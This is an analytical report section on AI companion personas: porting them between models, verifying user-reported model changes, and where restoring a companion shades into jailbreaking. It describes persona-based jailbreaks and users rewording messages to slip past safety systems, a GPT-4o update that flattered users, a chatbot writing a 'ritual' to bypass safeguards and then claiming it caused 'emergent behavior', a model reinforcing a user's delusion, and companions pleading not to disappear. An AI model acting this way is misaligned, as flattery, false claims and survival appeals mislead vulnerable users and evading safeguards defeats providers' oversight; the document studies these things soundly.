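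These findings count against Weathergirl's claim that a biography preserves the voice. A few exchanges copied word for word would probably preserve more of it than another paragraph of description. However, Choi and colleagues studied practical tasks rather than affectionate conversation. Copied exchanges can also carry over habits the user would prefer to lose.

### Sydney and the shortest possible description

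A very short description can be enough if the new model's training data already covers the character. Sydney was the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, famous for seeming sincere and for its unusual relationship with people. Microsoft changed the service within weeks so that users could no longer elicit the persona. By then, transcripts and articles had spread online, and these became part of the training data for later models.

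Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, compared two ways of reviving the persona: the full leaked Bing prompt and the single line "You are Sydney". They also ran the models with no system prompt. The models wrote animal fables, many about humans and AI. The plan was for 4,536 texts from 12 models, but the paper lists only 11 models.

Given the short line, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced strings of nearly identical phrases, one of Sydney's best-known habits. For example, a character in one fable could admit, "I don't know. I'm confused. I'm afraid. I made a mistake." Sydney's habit probably came from a badly chosen technical setting that the newer model doesn't share, so Claude may have learned it from texts by or about Sydney. The evidence is thin, because Milička and Bednářová give this as an example and don't count how often the pattern appears without the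 Sydney prompt.

The full prompt was less dependable. Under that prompt, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests, and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the fables anyway. The prompt cannot recreate the original Sydney even on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because the versions Bing used are no longer available. The prompt consisted partly of restrictions, including one against revealing the name Sydney, and the famous personality had emerged largely by accident.

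A private companion has no public record like Sydney's. Weathergirl has published Zeke's description, but one guide is far less coverage than Sydney received, so "You are Zeke" would give a new model very little to work with. Words like Trickster and Jester name figures that appear throughout the text these models train on, which may be why archetypes seem to help with porting. They can point different models towards a similar type of character, but the bobcat, the shared jokes and the way Zeke talks still have to be in the file.

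## Are the changes that users report real?

People who repair a companion or move it to another service usually already believe that it has changed. A typical success story says that an update made the companion worse and a certain phrase restored it. That story contains four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Something changed | Replies to the same messages from before and after, with enough of each to show how much they vary anyway |
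| The provider changed it | An admission from the provider, or technical records of which model answered |
| The user has named the right cause | A test that reverses one change and leaves everything else alone |
| The user's remedy fixed it | Similar bad spells, some with the remedy and some without |

### April 2025: the flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025, and users soon complained that it praised whatever they said. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company edited the system prompt in response late on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

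The users were right, even though OpenAI's standard evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. None of the checks OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the positive numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

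The cause was harder to identify. The software developer Willison (2025) compared the system prompts from before and after the Sunday edit. The old one contained the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one contained an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had also said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so the old line seemed a likely cause. OpenAI later said that the line wasn't the cause, and other observers pointed out that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

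In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the flattery to training. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI says the new system prompt, a stopgap, reduced much of the harm. So an instruction can help with a problem that began in training, and a companion user's custom instructions might help too, even if the user is wrong about the cause.

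The episode also makes other reports of change in GPT-4o more believable. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

### September 2025: another model answers

In September 2025, some ChatGPT users suspected that a different model was answering their emotional messages. OpenAI had announced part of this on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a model that reasons at length before it answers, "regardless of which model a person first selected".

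On 27 September, an investigation on X reported that the switching had begun. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by the user lex-au, says that telemetry (technical data that software produces as it runs) pointed to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Within about a day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a routing system. It worked message by message and covered "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder noted that this was broader than the acute distress OpenAI had first described.

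These users were right that OpenAI had changed something, and broadly right about how. Their evidence was unusually good, because a model's name in technical data is much more specific than a change in tone. Their complaint that the system was secret was only partly fair, since OpenAI had announced a narrower version. But TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that people could not turn the system off and that it was hard to tell when a switch happened. By October, a "Used GPT-5" note sometimes appeared under a rerouted reply, according to help text quoted in a forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025).

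This kind of routing can make almost any remedy look effective. Suppose someone writes about a bereavement, gets a formal answer from the safety model, and then types an anchor phrase about a private joke. The joke isn't a sensitive topic, so the message goes back to GPT-4o and the old voice returns, as it would have after any light remark.

### Later cases

Claude's users, many of them programmers, have twice complained of a decline in quality that Anthropic then confirmed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the first decline, in August and September 2025, to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users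 had repeated trouble while others saw nothing wrong, and both groups' conflicting reports were accurate.

Many users were right that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day, which, if true, rules out deliberate rationing as the explanation.

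The second decline came in spring 2026. On 14 April, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, could still describe it only as a "perceived decline". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later confirmed three changes to its coding tools:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used less reasoning by default, to reduce delays.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
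- From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies, and coding quality suffered.

Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but its staff could not at first reproduce the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

Anthropic's work on the system prompt shows what it takes to establish a cause. Weeks of testing had shown no decline, but when the company's engineers removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests after each removal, one test showed a 3% drop for two models. Companion users can run this kind of test only on their own custom instructions.

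The idle-session bug shows that a remedy can work even if the user doesn't know the cause. The bug lasted for the rest of the affected session, so starting a new session would probably have helped. A user who did this might have credited their carefully worded greeting, even though any greeting would have worked.

Other confirmed cases concern a model's manner, which is closer to what companion users complain about. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company then checked for verbal tics and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. It eventually traced the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", and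 the habit had also spread to replies without it. Users could hardly have guessed this cause. The finding also doesn't fully confirm their original complaint, because a model can be overfamiliar without mentioning goblins.

In March 2026, OpenAI conceded that GPT-5.2 Instant's tone could feel "cringe", which 9to5Mac described as overbearing or making unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. OpenAI's announcement of the replacement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, says that tone problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". In December, users reported that ChatGPT no longer called them by name unless they asked. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told an earlier model to use names less often, and admitted that it had overcorrected. That small change could feel like a sudden loss of affection to someone with an AI companion.

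These cases show that attentive users can notice real changes before a provider's tests detect them. But we can't use the cases to estimate how often users are right, because a company has little reason to publish an investigation that found nothing.

### Did GPT-4o's successors lose their empathy?

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, directly tested the famous complaint by #keep4o campaigners that newer models were colder than GPT-4o. They compared GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

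A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. They included a lonely retiree becoming dependent on the chatbot and a user attempting a romantic attachment. Each scenario had ten scripted user messages, and every model went through it five times, which produced 2,100 replies. All three models had the same short system prompt, which asked for warmth and honesty. An AI judge then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures. The main results were:

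| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Consistency within the conversation | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant (p = 0.115). If the models were equally empathetic, differences at least this large would still appear 11.5% of the time. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis and worse at holding back advice, and both differences were significant.

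The gaps in some scenarios were much larger than the averages suggest. In one involving a 17-year-old in acute distress with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In another, involving a user who had panic attacks, GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-5-mini for avoiding unsafe advice (9.68 against 7.64).

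Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this shift in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less predictable, so it sometimes produced unusually moving replies, which people remember better than average ones. They also think its steady refusal to give medical advice may have come across as care.

The explanation based on peaks is weak. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63), and o4-mini's varied more than either (0.81). The researchers argue that few ordinary ChatGPT users used o4-mini, so its best replies went unnoticed. That may be true, but the researchers didn't ask users which replies they remembered.

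The finding on empathy is also narrower than the title suggests. GPT-5-mini was the default for free users, but people who paid to keep GPT-4o would mostly have compared it with larger models. The study lists the older model only as GPT-4o, so it may not have tested the later version that many people were attached to. Average empathy scores were close to 9 for every model, so a better model could not have scored much higher. In the mental health scenarios alone, the newer models scored slightly higher on empathy, and that difference was significant.

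The judge was also an AI system, and it runs on a commercial platform that belongs to the first author's company. The researchers had not yet compared its scores with those of human experts. Such a judge might give full marks to a stock phrase of sympathy that a companion user would find hollow.

A bigger problem is that the study's measure of empathy may have missed what users were complaining about. The judge looked for emotional attunement, validation and reflection of the user's feelings. Campaigners called the new models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", which could equally describe a loss of humour, pet names or rhythm. The study scored none of these, and a reply can acknowledge someone's sadness but still sound nothing like the companion they knew. The models were also tested without a persona file or shared history.

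The safety results may explain part of the complaint, even though the empathy scores seem to contradict it. In the conversation with the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's crisis score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 10. A model that detects growing dependence will probably mention it, and a user who wanted an affectionate answer could easily find that cold. If so, users were right that the new models responded to them differently, and were wrong only if they meant that these models were worse at acknowledging feelings.

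### How false reports arise

Some reports of change are probably mistaken, and the simplest explanation is that replies ordinarily vary. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes what a model has learned from any single reply. The model calculates probabilities for many possible next words, and the service usually picks among them partly at random. The same message can therefore get a tender answer in one chat and a flat one in the next.

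Responses can vary widely even on serious subjects. In the self-harm scenario, GPT-4o received the same messages in all five runs but recognised the crisis early on in only three. Someone who had seen one good run and one bad one might reasonably have suspected that the model had been updated.

Expectation also makes these reports less reliable. A person who has just read about an update will look harder for signs of it, and may treat a short reply as proof when they would have ignored it a week earlier. Complaints on a forum can then multiply without any further change in the model. For the same reason, the timing of complaints after an update is weak evidence on its own that the model changed, unless people posted before they had heard about the update.

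Users also interpret odd replies through folk theories, the informal explanations people use to make sense of a technology. Lin describes two opposite theories about memory, that a model remembers everything about its user and that it remembers nothing. Someone who believes each conversation trains the companion, for example, could take a forgotten joke as a sign that the companion's character has been damaged, when the joke has only dropped out of the context window.

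In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), different people described ChatGPT as a kind of magic, a powerful search engine, or a single trained model. Such beliefs affect how people interpret a strange reply. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites research in which experienced users treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model was acting on its own and found it uncanny. According to *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), folk theories also influence whether people blame the model, its designers, or themselves for a manipulative reply.

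Users can hold on to a theory about their companion despite much contrary evidence. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) notes that people who see chatbots as humanlike may overlook failures that would otherwise make them reconsider a tool's reliability. A companion user who believes that the real character is trapped behind a filter can explain any reply by attributing warm ones to the character and cold ones to the filter.

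Many people ask the companion what happened. It may answer that an update has silenced it, or that it is still there underneath. But a model normally has no record of changes to its weights or to the service, so it produces an explanation that fits the conversation and the character. A leading question makes a dramatic answer more likely. The answer is useful only if the service has given the model the relevant facts. For example, when OpenAI confirmed routing, Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

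OpenAI used an AI system, Codex, to find the source of the goblin mentions, rather than asking the model to explain its own behaviour. It had Codex compare answers from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not, and then checked which reward had favoured the answers that mentioned them.

### How a useless ritual can appear to work

Suppose a companion sounds right in 80% of new chats and wrong in the other 20%, purely at random. The user gives a good chat 8 points and a bad one 3. The average over many chats is:

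0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7

Suppose a user performs a ritual that has no effect, and only after a bad chat. If each chat has a 20% chance of being bad, 100 chats will include about 20 bad ones, and so about 20 rituals. About 16 of those rituals will be followed by a good chat, so the ritual will seem to work four times out of five. The average score will rise from 3 for the bad chats to 7 for the chats that follow them.

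The ritual looks even more effective if the user repeats it after a failure. The chance of two more bad chats in a row is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so a good chat follows within two attempts 96% of the time. If the user performed the ritual only after good chats, the average would fall from 8 to 7, and the ritual would appear to do harm.

An unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, an effect called regression to the mean. It can make the fixes in most forum success stories look more effective than they were, because people rarely try to fix a companion that sounds right.

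The user could check by tossing a coin after each bad chat and performing the ritual only on heads. If the companion recovers equally often after tails, the ritual probably isn't helping. But if the ritual raised the recovery rate from 80% to 95%, a standard calculation suggests that the user would need about 75 bad chats with the ritual and 75 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At one chat a day, with one in five going badly, that would take about two years.

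Actual bad spells are often less random than this. A bug or a new system prompt can affect every chat for weeks, and users' rituals fail until the provider fixes the problem. Users then credit whatever they tried last. Some remedies do help, as the experiments with reminders showed, but users would usually see a better chat afterwards whether or not the remedy worked.

### Tips, threats and politeness

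Researchers have tested some of the methods that users of general chatbots believe improve a model's answers. One popular idea, from a social media post, was to offer a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 models by adding a sentence to the end of the prompt. Some versions promised a tip of between $1 and $1,000 for a perfect response, and another said that the user wouldn't tip. The no-tip version is a useful control because, if it changes the answers as much as the promises do, the money isn't the reason.

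A control like that matters because small changes in wording can have large effects by themselves. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, found that the same model could produce dramatically different results after small changes to the prompt or the scoring method. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) tested messages of "positive thinking" and likewise reports that trivial variations could change performance a great deal. In those tests, searching systematically for a better prompt worked better than writing encouragement by hand.

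The effect of threats seems to depend on the model. In one informal test on 300 questions, threats and other distractions had little effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made the smaller Claude 3 Haiku less accurate only when it wrote out its reasoning. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) tested emotional appeals by adding expressions of joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to prompts. Accuracy changed by about 2% at most, and the researchers remained uncertain whether such additions help.

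Studies disagree about how politeness affects a model's performance. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. It answered 84.8% correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a gap equal to two questions out of 50. A later paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), found that neutral or very friendly prompts generally worked better than very rude ones, and that GPT-4o did best with a neutral tone.

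The later paper also describes an earlier test of GPT-4 with eight levels of politeness. The rudest and politest prompts scored almost the same, at 76.5% and 75.8%. The lowest and highest scores, 73.9% and 79.1%, came from two neighbouring levels in the middle. A user who tried only those two could have concluded that slightly more politeness makes the model perform better.

All these tests except the informal one on threats used prompts without a companion's persona, and most counted correct answers. A phrase can change a chatbot's tone much more easily than its knowledge, so the tests don't count directly against anchor phrases. But they show how easily someone can attribute a difference to a phrase's meaning when some other change in wording would have had a similar effect.

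## When does restoring a companion become a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is input meant to make a model break limits its provider has set. A remedy that brings back a companion's voice may also bring back talk that the provider has since blocked. Whether the remedy is a jailbreak depends on which limits applied to that user at that time, and often can't be determined from its wording.

### Three acts that users describe alike

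| Act | Example | Limit involved |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a permitted tone | Asking for dry humour and shorter replies | None, because the provider lets users set this |
| Asking for a persona the provider discourages | Asking for a spouse who claims human feelings | The provider wants the model to hold back, and the model may decline |
| Trying to avoid a safety response | Rewording a message so that a safety system won't recognise it | A safeguard that the provider meant to apply |

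OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, contains hard rules, which no user can override, and defaults, which apply until a user asks for something else. Tone and style are the loosest defaults, and a model may adapt them to the conversation without instruction. Truthfulness is a firmer default that only an explicit instruction can change. So a companion that picks up its user's dry humour over several weeks is behaving as OpenAI intends, but drifting into agreement with the user's false beliefs would violate the default of truthfulness. The user may experience both changes as the companion growing closer.

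OpenAI lets users override its default against abuse, so a model should generally roast someone who asks for it, even though a request for a string of insults looks hostile. An affectionate message can be an attempt to evade a safeguard. Whether a message is allowed can also change from one month to the next. For some Replika subscribers, an erotic opening was permitted, then blocked, then permitted again in early 2023.

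Whether a limit failed is a separate question from whether the user meant it to. Some of the files that circulate in companion communities are written to get around limits on emotional attachment, and a newcomer might paste one in believing that it only restores a companion's voice. The provider's limit may then fail even though the newcomer didn't intend it.

The model's answer doesn't settle what the rules allow, either. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind changes to the document and can't cover every situation. A model may refuse something permitted or produce something forbidden, so a forum post reporting that a method worked doesn't show that the rules allow it.

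### Where users draw the line

P11, whose companion moved from ChatGPT to Grok, told Lee and colleagues that using a jailbreak would be "like trying to hack it". P11 was discussing whether it is right to enforce instructions on a companion, so the remark may have had as much to do with respect for the companion as with OpenAI's rules. Yet Lee and colleagues also cite P11 as someone who uses instructions to prevent safety responses, which P11 apparently didn't consider a jailbreak.

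Many participants in the study adjusted how they spoke to a companion to avoid refusals. Some chose their words with the safety system in mind. This falls under the third act in the table if the system was meant to catch what they were saying. If it had blocked a harmless message by mistake, rewording looks more like correcting a misunderstanding. Users often can't tell which has happened, because refusals seldom come with a full explanation.

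The statement P4 and P6 add about how they understand the relationship is harder to classify. If it is true, it gives the model information it would otherwise lack, and a provider might welcome that. But P4 and P6 add it to prevent a safety response. The model cannot check it, and someone who had lost track of what the companion was could write the same thing.

Some interviewees, including P11, believed that safety limits exist mainly to protect companies from liability. People who believe this have less reason to feel it is wrong to get around them. Others moved to more permissive services, and three interviewees praised Grok for having relatively few guardrails. Moving a companion to such a service doesn't break any limit on ChatGPT, but it may expose the user to the same risks OpenAI was trying to reduce.

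### What providers allowed in 2025 and 2026

Providers have discouraged some kinds of closeness without banning companions. Lee and colleagues quote a policy against a model "proactively" escalating emotional closeness, and cite Anthropic's constitution, its document on Claude's intended character, for a policy against "possessing human attributes". As quoted, the policy on closeness restricts what the model starts, but does not cover how it should respond when a user has requested a romance in the custom instructions.

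OpenAI's rules on sexual content are more specific. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 prohibited erotica except in contexts such as science, history, news and art, and users could not override this rule (OpenAI, 2025). One of its examples is a request for a steamy story about two people on a train. In the approved answer, the model declines to be explicit and then tells a story full of sexual tension. The rules therefore allowed a romantic scene as long as it was not explicit.

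The same document said that OpenAI was exploring a "grown-up mode" for erotica in age-appropriate settings. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had announced such a mode for ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to open it to verified adults in December but delayed the launch twice. On 25 March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that the company confirmed the decision the next day.

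Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026) reported one adviser's internal warning that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". An AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), adds that faulty age checks could have let millions of minors reach explicit content. TechSpot also gave a business reason, describing the pause as part of a turn towards enterprise products at a time when OpenAI already faced lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides. None of these reports shows which reason was decisive.

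In September 2026, the mode still had no launch date and the old restrictions on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). People who spent the winter preparing an erotic persona for the promised launch were therefore planning for a use that OpenAI had announced but never permitted.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November 2026, prohibit sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises children. They contain no general ban on companionship, romance or erotica about adults, but they do prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", a phrase they do not define. A user who breaks these rules may lose access to the service, which could also mean losing a companion on ChatGPT. OpenAI allows appeals.

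These usage policies govern what people may do, while the Model Spec governs how the model should respond. The difference helps explain a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, whose writer had asked ChatGPT about the coming adult mode and was told it would never allow explicit content. ChatGPT's answer was weak evidence of what the company would do, but the mismatch in the title can occur. An adult who asks ChatGPT for an explicit scene breaks no rule listed in the usage policies, yet the model should still decline under the Model Spec. If that person then tries to trick the model into writing the scene, they do break a rule.

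Whether restoring a companion counts as a jailbreak also depends on the user's age. In December 2025, OpenAI published principles for users under 18 that call for extra care with romantic or sexualised role-play, self-harm and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Fox News reported that with users aged 13 to 17, models must avoid immersive romantic role-play and first-person intimacy, even when nothing is graphic. A persona file for an affectionate but non-sexual boyfriend could therefore be acceptable in an adult's account but not in a 15-year-old's.

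### Why a new character can weaken a refusal

A warm persona breaks no rule by itself, but changing a model's character can affect what it refuses. Lu and colleagues tested this on the three open-weight models in which they had mapped the Assistant Axis. They used 1,100 prompts from an existing collection of persona-based jailbreaks, covering 44 categories of harm. Each prompt contained a harmful request and told the model to play someone likely to go along with it. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the requests came without a persona. Another AI model judged the replies and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

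The people who wrote those personas wanted harmful answers, so the figures don't show how often an affectionate companion would give one. A second experiment used a wider range of characters. The researchers asked the model to play one of 275 roles, gave it an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question and recorded whether the answer was harmful. They tried 440 harmful questions after each of 2,750 different openings.

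The further the first reply was from the default Assistant, the more often harmful answers followed. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies close to the Assistant. The correlation (r) was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance can account for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The character also matters, since the demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

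Because a correlation alone can't show that distance from the Assistant causes harmful replies, Lu and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity back towards the Assistant while the models answered the jailbreak prompts. The share of harmful replies fell significantly. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but offered a harmless alternative. For instance, when asked how to disrupt a business that damages the environment, Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism.

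The likely explanation is that post-training teaches the Assistant to refuse, and some of that refusal remains tied to the Assistant's character. If a provider relies on this tie to enforce a limit, a user who replaces the Assistant with a devoted boyfriend may weaken the limit unintentionally. A companion described as having firm values might lose less of this protection than one described only as loyal and obedient. The results for the angel and the demon suggest this, but the study did not test companions' persona files.

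The models were also smaller than those behind the leading chatbots and answered without a separate reasoning stage. Lu and colleagues say that none was a frontier model. ChatGPT or Claude might keep to its limits more reliably when playing another character, so the percentages are better read as evidence that persona and safety can be linked than as an estimate of the risk on those services.

### Limits that don't depend on the character

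A provider can also place limits where the persona has less influence. OpenAI says that safety depends on monitoring, enforcement and other layers as well as on the model's behaviour. The main options differ in what a change of character can do to them:

| Limit | How it works | Effect of a new persona |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model declines as it writes | May weaken the limit |
| Activation capping | The developer keeps the model's internal activity near the Assistant | The limit weakens less, and the model can still play a role |
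| Routing | A system sends certain messages to another model | Little direct effect if the system judges the message alone |
| Account enforcement | The provider detects misuse and can withdraw access | Little direct effect, if the provider detects the misuse |

Activation capping reduces harmful advice while still letting a model play a role. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a criminal. Without capping, it consistently gave unethical advice at first, and it refused only half the time even after ordinary questions had drawn it back towards the Assistant. With capping, Qwen still took on the role from the start, but it refused requests for unethical advice or suggested ethical alternatives.

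Capping reduced successful attacks by nearly 60%, but between a quarter and just over a third of all attacks would still succeed.

ChatGPT's router can pass a message about self-harm to a different model however devoted the companion's persona is, because routing doesn't depend on the persona to detect the problem. But the router can miss such messages or reroute harmless ones.

OpenAI also describes automated detection, crisis resources for the user's area, and loss of access for people who may be planning violence. Withdrawing access works whatever character the model is playing, but it happens after a problem is detected and can't improve the reply the user has already read.

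### Do abrupt refusals protect users?

Lee and colleagues doubt that restricting companionship is the best way to keep people safe. The people they studied rarely ended a relationship because of a safety limit and instead looked for ways around it. They often described abrupt, cold redirections as a cause of distress or even grief, and one survey respondent felt "made fun of" for oversharing. On this view, blocking companionship may hurt people without stopping the behaviour the provider is worried about.

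The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because people who lost interest and left after a few refusals probably did not answer the survey. A safety response can also help people who keep using the companion, if it gets them through a bad night.

The case for restriction is based on concerns about dependence and crises. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI reported less loneliness and better mental health, and few reported harm. But some acknowledged emotional dependency, and the sample consisted of the most popular posts in a supportive forum. The advisers' warnings about adult mode were predictions about a product that never launched, and the claims in the lawsuits over suicides are allegations.

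Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations show how such harm could arise without a jailbreak. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." The user had only kept pressing the model to say more about its inner life, so a rule against jailbreaks would not have prevented this answer. With activation capping, Qwen gave more measured answers and did not reinforce the belief. This evidence comes from a single conversation with an invented user.

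The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Lee and colleagues object mostly to limits that take the companion away, and to the coldness of those limits. The advisers fear what a companion might say to someone in danger. A provider could try to meet both concerns by having the model refuse in the companion's voice, much as the model does in OpenAI's approved answer to the request for a steamy story, where it declines the explicit part and continues the romance.

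It is unknown whether this would work in a crisis. A familiar voice might persuade someone to call a friend when an unfamiliar one couldn't, or it might give that person another reason to stay in the chat. Finding out would require testing both kinds of refusal with real companion users and comparing the results, which neither the interviews nor the simulations did.

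## How much of the steering comes from the model?

When a user brings a companion back with a persona file, the model has often written part of the file or first come up with the traits it describes. Such a file may work just as well as one the user devised alone, but its success is weaker evidence of the user's control because it is less clear who chose the character.

The user and the model can shape a companion in a loop:

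1. The model picks up the user's interests and way of talking.
2. The user saves the replies they like best.
3. The model turns those replies into a persona file or a set of instructions.
4. The user loads the file into later chats, and the model writes replies that fit it.

Lee and colleagues' interviewees described every part of this loop. One of them, P9, thought a companion flirted because it was copying P9's personality. One survey respondent said that a companion had chosen its name "not steered or guided" in any way, and another's companion kept changing names until "he stabilized as his own self". Whether a user gave no guidance is hard to check, because a model can respond to hints that the user doesn't notice giving.

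The model also supplied some of the tools that users later steered with. P10's companion proposed many of the boundaries the pair agreed on. Companions suggested role-plays, rituals and imaginary worlds to P3, P7 and P11, and these became recurring anchor points in the relationships. Survey respondents rated their own influence on the relationship highest, followed by the companion's and then the AI company's.

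A user can have a lot of control without writing anything. Suppose one reply in ten is teasing, and the user saves only those. A file based on them will describe a teasing companion even if the model wrote every word, because the user chose the replies. Someone who asks the model to describe itself and pastes the first answer into the file has chosen much less.

Chat logs show the loop in more detail than interviews can. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One had asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would maintain its personality despite safeguards. The chatbot wrote one about a character who was "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot then told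 the user that the message had worked, claiming it had caused "emergent behavior". All 19 logs contained signs of delusional thinking, so they don't show how common this is among companion users.

### What models write without a user

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write their own system prompts, with no person choosing among the drafts. Each model started with an empty prompt and could write a new one, try it in test conversations, and then adopt it or declare the work finished. Each model had nine runs. Stroganov gave no goal in some runs, and in others told the models to make themselves happier or better.

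Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the work finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue past the usual limit, and it went through 101 rounds of additions. The stopping point generally depended more on the model than on the goal, although Grok-4 was an exception. All six models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity.

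How a persona file changes therefore depends partly on the model editing it. A companion that maintains its own file might keep adding to it on GPT-4o but soon stop editing it on Claude. However, these models were not playing romantic partners, and Stroganov measured what the prompts said, which may differ from how the models would behave under them.

### Appeals for preservation

Some of the companions that urged their users to move to another service also pleaded with them. P7 and P9 told Lee and colleagues that their companions, like P3's, had said they were afraid of disappearing. P7's companion seemed to panic, and P9's asked P9 for a voice call.

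These appeals are weak evidence of a wish to survive. They suit the role of a devoted partner, and they resemble what doomed machines say in science fiction, which is part of models' training data. The user may also have introduced the fear by mentioning an update. Moving to another service also would not preserve the model that produced the plea.

The evidence would be stronger if a model made the same appeal when users had shown no worry and when its character was described as content to end. That would suggest the appeal came from the model rather than from the role or the user, though it wouldn't show that the model felt anything.

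An appeal can change what people do whether or not the model has any feeling or intention behind it. Lee and colleagues found that expressions of vulnerability often strengthened the bond between user and companion, and they think the appeals probably motivated users to act. The effect could also build on itself if a user saves the plea in a memory document. The next model will read that this companion fears disappearing and may repeat the plea, which the user could then take as proof that the same companion survived the move to a new model.

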